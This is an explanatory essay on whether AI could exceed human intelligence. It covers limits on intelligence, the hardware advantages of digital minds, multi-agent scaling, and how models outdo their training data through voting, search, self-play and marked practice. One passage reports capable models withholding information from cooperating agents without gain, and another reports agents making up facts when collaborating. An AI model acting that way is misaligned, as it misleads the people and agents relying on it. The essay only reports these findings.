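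The effect of working memory is harder to judge. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations rarely go beyond about three causal factors and six steps, whereas computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. One of Klein's examples is a professor who used only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. His main mistake was to believe the government's promise to be ruthless about closing unproductive factories. Sotala infers that adding even one more variable, the government's caution, might have improved the forecast considerably. The example could equally support the opposite view, since three well-chosen variables were enough for a fairly accurate forecast. Sotala also warns that working memory in a brain is not like memory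 in a computer, and that it may depend on telling relevant information from irrelevant, a skill that more chips would not supply by themselves.

Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). The idea is that if intelligence rises gradually over evolutionary time, the first species able to start a civilisation will be only just intelligent enough to do so. Nobody can test this, because we know of only one such species. Our species is about 300,000 years old and took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, so people with much the same brains went without civilisation for 96% of that time. That is still quick compared with the six million years or so since our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees, but the delay suggests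 that climate, population and accumulated knowledge mattered as well as brains. Even if humans are near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, that doesn't show how much higher intelligence can go.

Yudkowsky's argument about exceptional people starts with the brain design that all humans share. The physical differences between Einstein's brain and an average physicist's are tiny compared with the differences between either and a chimpanzee's, so a small change in a brain can apparently make a large difference to what a person achieves. Even compared with a chimpanzee's brain, a human's is only about four times larger. According to Sotala, Yudkowsky concludes that human brains must have better organisation as well as more neurons, and that steady gains in ability don't always need exponentially more hardware.

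Sotala supports the general point with a study that identified more than 5,000 exceptionally able young Americans between 1972 and 1997 and followed their later careers. If more ability stopped helping at some level within the human range, we would expect people in the top 1% to have similarly successful careers.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Gained tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
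|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | not given | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | not given | not given | 19% |

The figures are good evidence that ability still matters at the top of the human range, but they don't show that biology explains the difference, because able children may also get better schools and more encouragement. Tenure is a competition for a limited number of posts, so a slightly better candidate can win one without producing much better science. In the most able group, 81% never earned a patent. An argument from this table to superintelligence has to assume that the trend continues beyond the most intelligent person who ever lived.

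The argument that there is room above human ability depends mostly on biological limits that a machine would not share. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's comparisons make the conclusion more plausible, but they are analogies. The argument does not establish how much room there is or which tasks have it.

### Limits that no intelligence removes

Some limits apply to every mind, however it is built. Genewein and colleagues group them into six kinds and conclude that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

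| Kind of limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, or storing unlimited information in a finite space |
| Real time | Speeding up an experiment on cells, the weather or an economy when no simulation is accurate enough to replace it |
| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly or without materials and energy, and making certain arrangements of matter at all |
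| Ignorance | Predicting or controlling a system perfectly from incomplete and imprecise measurements |
| Computational complexity | Solving the worst cases of some problems within any practical amount of time |
| Logic | Finding a general method that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, or proving every truth of arithmetic in one consistent system |

Genewein and colleagues admit that the list does little to help predict particular abilities. It doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1750. Answering such questions would also require knowing how close people already are to the relevant limit.

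Brains are nowhere near the physical limits on computing. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could in theory erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A common rough estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ signals between neurons a second. Even if each signal did the work of a thousand bit erasures, physics would allow several thousand times as much computing on the same power. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* goes further, replying to the inventor Jeff Hawkins that the physical limits easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system. The calculation doesn't establish that, because it shows how much computing is possible but not how much ability that computing would produce.

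Prediction is different, because in some systems every improvement is extremely expensive. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubles every τ days, a forecast stays useful for

T = τ × log₂(E / e₀)

where e₀ is the error in the first measurement and E is the largest error that the user can tolerate. Suppose that errors double every two days. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely then buys about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so extends the forecast by 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement buys another 20 days. To extend the forecast by a year, one would have to measure about 10⁵⁵ times more precisely. The real atmosphere is probably less forgiving than this, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

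Intelligence can still help by producing a better model of the system and getting more out of existing measurements. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere, and Sotala uses it as an example of a field that became predictable as forecasters learned more. He also argues that a machine would not need to see far ahead to outperform people. Chess players can't plan a whole game at the first move, but an expert responds to each new position better than a novice. Similarly, an AI that couldn't plan everything in advance might still win by revising its plan faster and more skilfully than its opponents.

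Chance sets a firmer limit. Suppose a coin is weighted to land heads 70% of the time. In experiments of this kind, people tend to guess heads about 70% of the time, which makes them right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A program that always guesses heads is right 70% of the time. No person or machine can do better in the long run, so the headroom is 12 percentage points. With a fair coin there is no headroom, even though everyone is right only about half the time, so poor human performance is not in itself a sign of headroom. Most real fields lie between these cases. Sotala notes that in poker and war the best moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. Researchers disagree about where political forecasting and persuasion belong, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect little headroom in either.

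Computational hardness is often less of an obstacle than it sounds. Finding the shortest round trip through 20 cities means choosing among about 60 quadrillion routes, and the number grows rapidly as cities are added. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large case quickly. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such hardness results usually describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points by ruling out most of the alternatives without checking them one by one. On small maps, people can draw routes only a few per cent longer than the shortest, which leaves little room for improvement, but nobody could do this by hand for 85,900 points.

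The need for experiments affects some fields much more than others. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, argues that knowledge requires interaction with the world, so an AI would have to learn slowly. Sotala replies that records can also provide feedback. Strong chess players spend more time trying to predict the moves in grandmasters' published games than playing, and an AI could similarly test its understanding of people against recorded conversations. He thinks that mathematics and software security need little contact with the outside world, while physics would probably need new experiments. This seems right, but records help only if someone has collected the relevant data, and there is no data on the long-term effects of a drug that nobody has taken yet.

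### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei proposed a way to think about these limits together in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more unit of labour or land. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking the same question about the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much better would the result be if the people or machines working on a problem were cleverer, and what else would hold them back? He lists five limiting factors:

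- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, because even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today
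- constraints from humans, including laws, the rules for clinical trials, and the public fears and regulation that held back nuclear power and supersonic flight
- the laws of physics.

A field can have a lot of headroom even when extra ability would bring little immediate progress. A far better theory of particle physics may exist, for example, but a cleverer physicist might make no progress towards it this year because the deciding measurements need a machine that nobody has built. AI could therefore become far better than humans at reasoning about physics without becoming far better at making discoveries.

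Amodei thinks that most of these factors limit intelligence less over time, because an intelligent enough system can find ways around them, such as better laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He treats only the laws of physics as absolute limits. On this basis he predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. He did not derive the figure from a model, and his company sells the technology.

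For his prediction to come true, AI would have to do more than speed up thinking. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and planning and six of waiting for patients' results. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to six years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast. To do much better, the AI would have to get more useful drugs out of the trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If an AI could identify all the failures beforehand, the same number of trials would yield ten times as many useful drugs, although no single trial would finish sooner. Tenfold is the upper limit of this kind of gain, and reaching it would require every failure to be foreseeable from existing data. Some failures surely are foreseeable, but nobody knows how many.

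### Why couldn't the limit be us?

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that belief in a superhuman AI takeover rests on five assumptions without evidence, which makes it more like a religious belief. One of his objections is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing, but a comparison on a single stated task avoids that problem. Three of his other objections bear on whether there is room above human ability: no dimension of intelligence is infinite, imitating human thought in other materials will be expensive, and intelligence is only one factor in progress.

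Kelly observes that every physical quantity is finite and asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above us. It could be only slightly above us, or we could already have reached it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the limit as obviously distant. But the claim that AI will far exceed humans doesn't require unlimited intelligence, since a finite limit can still be far above human ability. In chess, shogi and Go, the limit turned out to be well above the world champions, even though they had centuries of study behind them. Games are a favourable sample because they have fixed rules and a clear winner. They show that humans aren't always at the limit, but they don't show that there is room above human ability in medicine or politics.

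Kelly's point about cost applies mainly to machines that copy the way people think. Chess programs don't, and they run on a phone. For AI in general, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task is falling by a factor of at least four a year. If past trends in chips and software held for another decade, a job that now costs $1 billion would cost about $1,000. The estimate covers only jobs that AI can already do, and more capable systems might need much more computing.

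His third objection is the strongest, and close to what Amodei says. More thinking will not reveal how a medicine affects people over twenty years. Kelly and Amodei differ mainly over how far intelligence can get around such obstacles, a question that has to be settled one field at a time. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), calls his case unconvincing and says it is almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours, though not soon.

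### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in 2017. He was arguing against an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI, but his reasons also apply to whether there is room above human ability. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes and answers his main points.

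Chollet argues that intelligence can't be separated from a body, senses and surroundings. Putting a human brain in an octopus's body would not make the octopus clever, he says, because the brain developed to run a human body in a human world. He adds that people's IQ is only loosely related to what they achieve, and that most of our problem-solving ability lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions, not in individual brains. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore soon be limited by them. He also notes that no intelligent being has ever designed anything smarter than itself, and concludes that progress will continue at a roughly steady pace.

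Morning Coffee accepts much of this but sees it as "a recipe, not a restriction". AI systems already have surroundings, since they use the internet and have begun to run experiments in automated laboratories. A company can also run many copies of a system that share work, which gives the machines something like a society of their own. Developers can give AI more of these things if it needs them. Morning Coffee also considers it circular to argue that people can't design anything smarter than themselves because nobody has done so yet. That premise is already false in narrow fields, since the best chess programs would beat their programmers.

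The evidence on achievement supports both sides. The ablest young people in Sotala's table earned patents at five times the rate of the lowest quarter of the top 1%, so extra ability made a difference even at that level, whatever their surroundings. But most of them earned none, so ability alone was not enough. Chollet's argument is persuasive against the idea that a machine could master the world by reasoning alone, without tools or experiments, but it is much weaker against a machine that has read most of what civilisation has written and can use the same instruments as people. Scientists in the same laboratory have almost identical surroundings, yet some make far more discoveries than others.

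## What advantages do computers have over brains?

A machine could outperform people even if it reasoned no better than they do, because it runs on a computer. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computing gets faster or cheaper. Most of them arise because a computer can read, store and copy a program's entire state, which nobody can do with a brain.

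### Six advantages

Computers can take in and put out information faster than brains can. An adult reads roughly 250 words a minute, so a 100,000-word book takes nearly seven hours. A language model can take in several books in seconds, because it processes many words at once. This speed should help most in work that is mostly reading, such as searching court records for precedents. It helps less in surgery, where the machine also needs fast sensors and motors.

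More computing power can speed up the processing between input and output, either by making each step in a chain of reasoning faster or by running many chains in parallel. Faster steps help with a long proof, in which each line depends on the one before, while parallel chains, like Bostrom's collectives, help with work that splits into independent parts.

People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. A language model's working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which in some recent models holds about 1,500 pages. A programmer who changes one part of a large program has to remember or look up which other parts depend on it, whereas a model can hold them all in its context window. However, it may not use them well. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that the models of the time often missed a relevant passage in the middle of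 a long text. Models also memorise far more than people do, including large parts of the internet.

A program can move to another computer, sometimes while it is running. This lets it use each new generation of chips without relearning everything, though it does not make the program any cleverer. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls such a model "immortal" because its knowledge outlasts any particular machine. By contrast, when an experienced surgeon retires, her hospital loses much of what she knew.

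Computers can exactly copy what an AI system has learned as well as its code. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and training the next one takes just as long. Once an AI system has a skill, another copy requires only the computing power to run it. Genewein and colleagues apply this to the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed for progress in computer chips. If the researchers were programs, a company could multiply them by 20 within hours by taking computing power from other jobs, or within weeks by installing more. Copying adds more systems but does not make each one more skilled.

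Digital systems can share experience directly. One copy of a system can record everything it sees and does, and other copies can train on the record. But a record may leave out the reasons for an action. If a driver brakes because she hears a siren and the recording has no sound, a system that learns from it may draw the wrong conclusion about when to brake.

Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, also covers speed, copying and the transfer of skills. It adds advantages from changing the mind itself, such as improving its algorithms, designing new mental modules and altering its motivation. Genewein and colleagues treat most of these separately, as part of recursive improvement. Sotala also lists freedom from human biases and perfect co-operation between copies.

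More capable models have not automatically been more co-operative. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told AI agents to maximise their group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

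### How identical networks pool what they learn

Hinton's belief that machines may soon be much more intelligent than people rests largely on a particular way of sharing experience. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Suppose that n identical copies each study different data. Copy i works out a change gᵢ to the weights that would improve its performance on its own data. The copies then average these changes, and every copy makes the same update:

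new weights = old weights + (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Copies of an AI model can share changes to their connections, so they stay identical and each learns from data that any of them has seen. People have to share what they learn through words, because no two brains have the same wiring and a change to the connections in one wouldn't work in another.

Copies of an AI model can exchange information much faster than people can. Human language conveys about 39 to 60 bits a second, according to the blog post *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview transcript on the site CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits when they average the changes to those connections. At 60 bits a second, a person would have to talk for more than 500 years to convey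 that much. The comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, because many of the trillion bits matter very little and a short sentence can tell an expert a great deal.

In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean critic objects that the AI systems people use don't learn this way. Their weights change mainly when the developer prepares a new version. A chatbot can seem to learn about its user because the program stores earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads. The critic also argues that copies on different servers may call for opposite changes to the weights, and that small hardware differences keep their calculations from being identical.

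The first point is correct, so when one of ten thousand working copies discovers something, the discovery does not immediately reach the others. The other two points are weaker, because developers routinely average changes across many chips when they train large models, and neither conflicting changes nor rounding differences have prevented that from working. Hinton says this averaging is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. For now, the advantage therefore applies mostly during training.

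### Neurons and processors

A popular argument for machine superiority compares the speeds of neurons and processors. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. If thinking sped up in proportion, a machine could do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

The brain makes up for its slow components by using tens of billions of them at once. By a rough estimate, it sends 10¹⁵ signals a second, which is about the number of simple calculations that one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform in that time. On this measure the ten-million-fold gap in component speed disappears, although a nerve signal and a calculation are not the same unit of work.

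A processor also needs many cycles for each step of thought. For each word fragment that a typical language model writes, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second, the model can add at most 30 fragments a second to any one answer. At that rate, a 2 GHz processor goes through about 67 million cycles per fragment, but the model still writes about nine times as fast as a person speaks.

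Spreading a model over more chips makes it faster, but Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data can end up taking longer than calculating. The chips can fetch the model's weights once and use them for many conversations, so running many copies at moderate speed is usually cheaper than running one copy very fast.

More thinking doesn't produce proportionally better results either. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million word fragments, and used the Elo scale from chess to rate each system against itself at different budgets. It compared them with a baseline system that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. With ten attempts against one, this baseline has a 10/11 (91%) chance of producing the best result, which corresponds to a lead of 400 points. Each further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400. The agents' rate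 of improvement peaked and then fell as their budgets grew, and in the long run they did no better than the baseline. If that pattern holds, ten million times as much thinking would bring at most seven gains of 400 points.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller gain from extra time. Letting an agent work on a machine-learning task for 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100.

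### Many fast copies on one project

Suppose 20 engineers need five years to develop a new battery. A company gives the job to 1,000 copies of an AI that is as good as one of these engineers and works ten times as fast. Together the copies can do the work of 10,000 engineers, or 500 times as much as the original team. If the work could be divided perfectly, they would finish in less than four days.

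But suppose that one of the five years goes on charging and discharging test cells until they wear out, a fixed delay like the wait for patients' results in a drug trial. The copies finish the other four years' work in about three days and then wait for a year. The project is therefore only 4.96 times as fast as before. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument behind the general formula, now known as Amdahl's law:

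S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that can be sped up, N is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes. However large N is, S never exceeds 1/(1 − p). If 20% of the work cannot be sped up, the whole project becomes at most five times faster, even with a billion copies of the AI.

Which tasks belong in the 20% depends on whether the company adds more copies or makes each copy faster. Extra copies don't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the last, but a faster copy finishes it sooner. The battery tests are the only part that neither change speeds up.

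*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people who work with AI agents, and treats human judgement about unfamiliar problems as the part that more agents can't speed up. An AI that could make those judgements itself would remove that limit, but it would still have to wait for the batteries. It could work on other designs while it waited, so the company might end the year with dozens of new batteries instead of one.

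### When do more agents help?

The battery example assumes that the copies can divide their work without creating extra work. In practice, they have to exchange information, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the group. Ten members form 45 pairs, while 1,000 members form 499,500. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, concluded in 1975 that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

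*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of group, using 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Each group had the same total computing budget as a single agent. The table shows how the worst and best kinds of group differed from single agents in average score on five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | Worst kind of group | Best kind of group |
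|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Routine office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among AI agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another searches the news, but planning in Minecraft is not. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A group with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed a separate agent, and used much of its budget on messages. Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone, because there was less room for improvement and coordination still used part of the budget.

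Larger groups of agents seem to do better when each new agent brings its own computing power. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), up to 1,024 agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch within six hours. No manager assigned the work. Each agent announced which part it would take, tested its code and merged it into a shared version. For pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, a single agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents therefore added only about 4 percentage points. The larger groups also worked faster. The 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, which the single agent had not managed after two hours.

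Wang and colleagues found that a team can become too large. On all four tasks where they tried big teams, 100 agents scored lower than 64. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best team's result counting, beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Their explanation is statistical. If the scores of independent attempts follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, the best of N attempts scores, for large N, about

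μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Agents that share discoveries raise μ, and separate teams provide more attempts to choose from. A single large team makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from choosing the best. But the square root grows slowly, rising only from 3.0 to 4.3 as the number of attempts goes from 100 to 10,000, so adding independent agents soon stops helping much.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the two studies' apparent disagreement about very large teams. A program like pandoc has many functions that different agents can write separately. The tasks that Wang and colleagues chose, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, reward only the best solution, and large groups tend to settle on one approach too early.

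According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because human researchers moved agents between problems and passed on insights, and nobody tried a single agent for comparison. In the experiments reported in *Avalon-M1*, the amount of code grew more slowly than the number of agents, while the number of public messages grew faster.

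Messages also lose information. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gave two models different information about the same problem and found that they did worse together than a single model could at its best. Some agents made up facts neither had stated. Pairs like these communicate in words, so they have the same narrow channel as people and get no benefit from sharing weights. Genewein and colleagues expect future AI groups to communicate at much higher bandwidth. An AI chief executive could then in effect talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management. Experiments with agents that exchange text can't test whether this would work.

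### The disadvantages of digital hardware

Digital computers use a lot of energy. A single H100 chip can draw 700 watts, while a brain uses 20. Hinton explains that digital computers need high power and precise manufacturing so that different machines can run exactly the same model. Analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying signals, could use far less power by exploiting the peculiarities of each device. But what a device learned would work only on that device and would be lost when it failed. Another device could learn to imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". So a machine that saved energy this way would lose exact copying and weight sharing, two of the main advantages digital computers have over brains.

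A digital system also has to convert light, sound and pressure into numbers before it can use them, and convert its decisions back into movement. These conversions take time and lose detail. A robot arm can move only as fast as its motors allow, however fast the program runs.

According to Genewein and colleagues, the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that fast communication may be a disadvantage. He compares how much a mind can process with how much it can take in and send out. The ratio is about 20 trillion for a brain that handles 10¹⁵ signals a second and speaks at 50 bits a second, and about 2,500 for an H100 chip with a network connection of 400 billion bits a second. Because people can say so little of what they think, they have to form deep models of the world and of each other, so that a few words are enough. Machines that can send all their data may never need such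 abstractions, and so may not learn to form them.

The argument is plausible for machines that learn only from raw data, but language models learn from human writing, which already contains people's abstractions. They also have their own bottleneck: their weights can't store all their training text word for word, so they have to find patterns in it. Genewein and colleagues think training on human data helps to some extent, but leave open whether it is enough.

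### Better equipment or better intelligence?

A sceptic can accept all six advantages and still deny that they amount to greater intelligence. On this view, speed, memory and copying are better equipment for the same kind of thinking. Typing faster, for example, does not make someone a better novelist. The sceptic may add that an expert can explain any real insight to a patient learner, so people could follow any thought a machine had.

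Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would not be superintelligence. Many of the predicted effects of AI, such as new medicines or a flood of cyberattacks, also depend on what the systems produce and how quickly, so they could happen whether or not the systems count as superintelligent. Even a patient person has only one lifetime to learn in, so they could never understand the whole of an argument that took 500 years to read, even if they could understand any page of it.

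This reply doesn't work for claims that a machine will have better ideas than any person, because more time and more people don't always make up for a lack of ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. With advice from several strong young players, they played far better than most of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves.

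## How can a machine outdo the people it learned from?

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. It guesses the next word fragment, and training adjusts its weights to make the real continuation more likely. A perfect predictor of amateur chess games would play like an amateur, mistakes included, because this training never rewards a better move than the one the person made. For this reason, a common objection to forecasts of superhuman AI is that a system that learns from human work can at best match it.

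A system that only copies one person can't outdo that person. Developers know four ways past that limit: averaging out many people's errors, searching through many possible answers, self-play, and practice on tasks that a computer can mark. Each needs conditions that many fields don't offer.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has the probability

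P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of eleven. With 101 such judges the figure is about 98%. No judge has improved, but they make different mistakes and outvote each other's. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven would be right just 25% of the time. And if all eleven had learned the same error from the same textbook, their votes would be worth no more than one.

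A model that learns from many people can take such a vote without anyone organising it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, without the rules or any indication of which moves were good.

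The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system behind chess ratings. On his scale, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 0.76, and one with a 400-point lead about 0.91, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After each game a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant, often 20. With K = 20, a player gains 1.8 points for beating someone rated 400 points lower and loses 18.2 points if beaten by them. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a later system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

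The model limited to 1000 played at roughly 1450, which implies an expected score of about 93% against the best players it had learned from. The model limited to 1300 reached about 1500. Both reached these ratings only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks a move other than the one it rates most probable. At a temperature of 1, the model makes each move about as often as the players did, including blunders, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting such a model can't outperform the best player it learned from. Near zero, it always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where weak players often make serious mistakes.

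The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its data had too little variety, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in those games than in the games with a lower limit. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but players rated 1500 seem to share the same weaknesses, and a vote can't remove a weakness that most voters share. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert couldn't.

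Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on what these experts wrote still answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' right answers agreed while their wrong ones were scattered. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, but a model can still gain if people write mostly about what they know, so that lawyers, for example, write most of the text on law. A model may also combine a fact that only one expert knows with a fact that only another knows to reach an answer that nobody in its training data had. Combining facts in this way is a more promising source of discoveries than voting, though the facts have to fit together in a way the model can learn.

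### Searching through many possibilities

A chess program that can only count pieces judges positions very crudely. It still plays much better if it tries each move, then each reply, and counts the pieces several moves later, because it can then avoid a capture that looks good but loses the queen. In the same way, a program that has copied its judgement from people can outplay them by applying that judgement to far more positions than they have time to consider.

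Search also works on problems with a single right answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that finds a correct proof once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of finding at least one in 256 attempts. The correct proof then has to be identified, which a program for checking formal proofs can do almost perfectly.

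Picking a right answer from many attempts is much harder with an unreliable checker. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 100. In 100,000 attempts it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. Harder problems, where right answers are rarer, therefore need better checkers. A panel that judges business plans makes many more mistakes than a proof checker, and the more plans it chooses from, the more likely it is that the winner only looks good.

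### Learning from games against itself

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, learned without any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a neural network that played at random and knew only the rules. It improved by repeating this loop:

1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
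2. A search explores possible continuations, preferring moves that look strong or that it has rarely tried. How often it tries each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**.
3. The program chooses a move from **π** and carries on, playing both sides, until the game ends with the result z.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².
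5. The updated network plays the next games.

The first term of the loss is smaller when the network predicts results more accurately. The second is smaller when the moves the network favors without searching match those it would favor after searching, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. Because the search looks further ahead than the network does, the network is always learning from a slightly stronger player. Once the network catches up, the search becomes stronger too, because it uses the improved network.

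AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so the objection about copying doesn't apply to it. It overtook Stockfish, a champion program at the time, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's chips generating games. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which to examine. It also found the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

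Chess offers unusually good conditions for learning by practice, because its rules provide a perfect simulator and referee that require almost no computation. A program that practised medicine on simulated patients would also learn the simulation's errors. AlphaZero's skills were also narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

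Self-play is also prone to shared errors. If both sides overlook the same weakness, neither exploits it and the network never learns to defend against it. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that lost to human amateurs but usually beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play.

### Practising on tasks a computer can mark

Since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, developers have trained language models in a similar way on problems with checkable answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the signals they can use, among them correct answers, passed software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores. The model before this stage is the base model, which has learned mainly by predicting text. It writes several attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning, and a program marks the result 1 or 0. In a common method, attempt i then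 gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its mark, r̄ is the average mark for that problem and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. No person has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can learn methods that nobody wrote down.

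If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average and every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore gets no training signal from the problems beyond its present ability.

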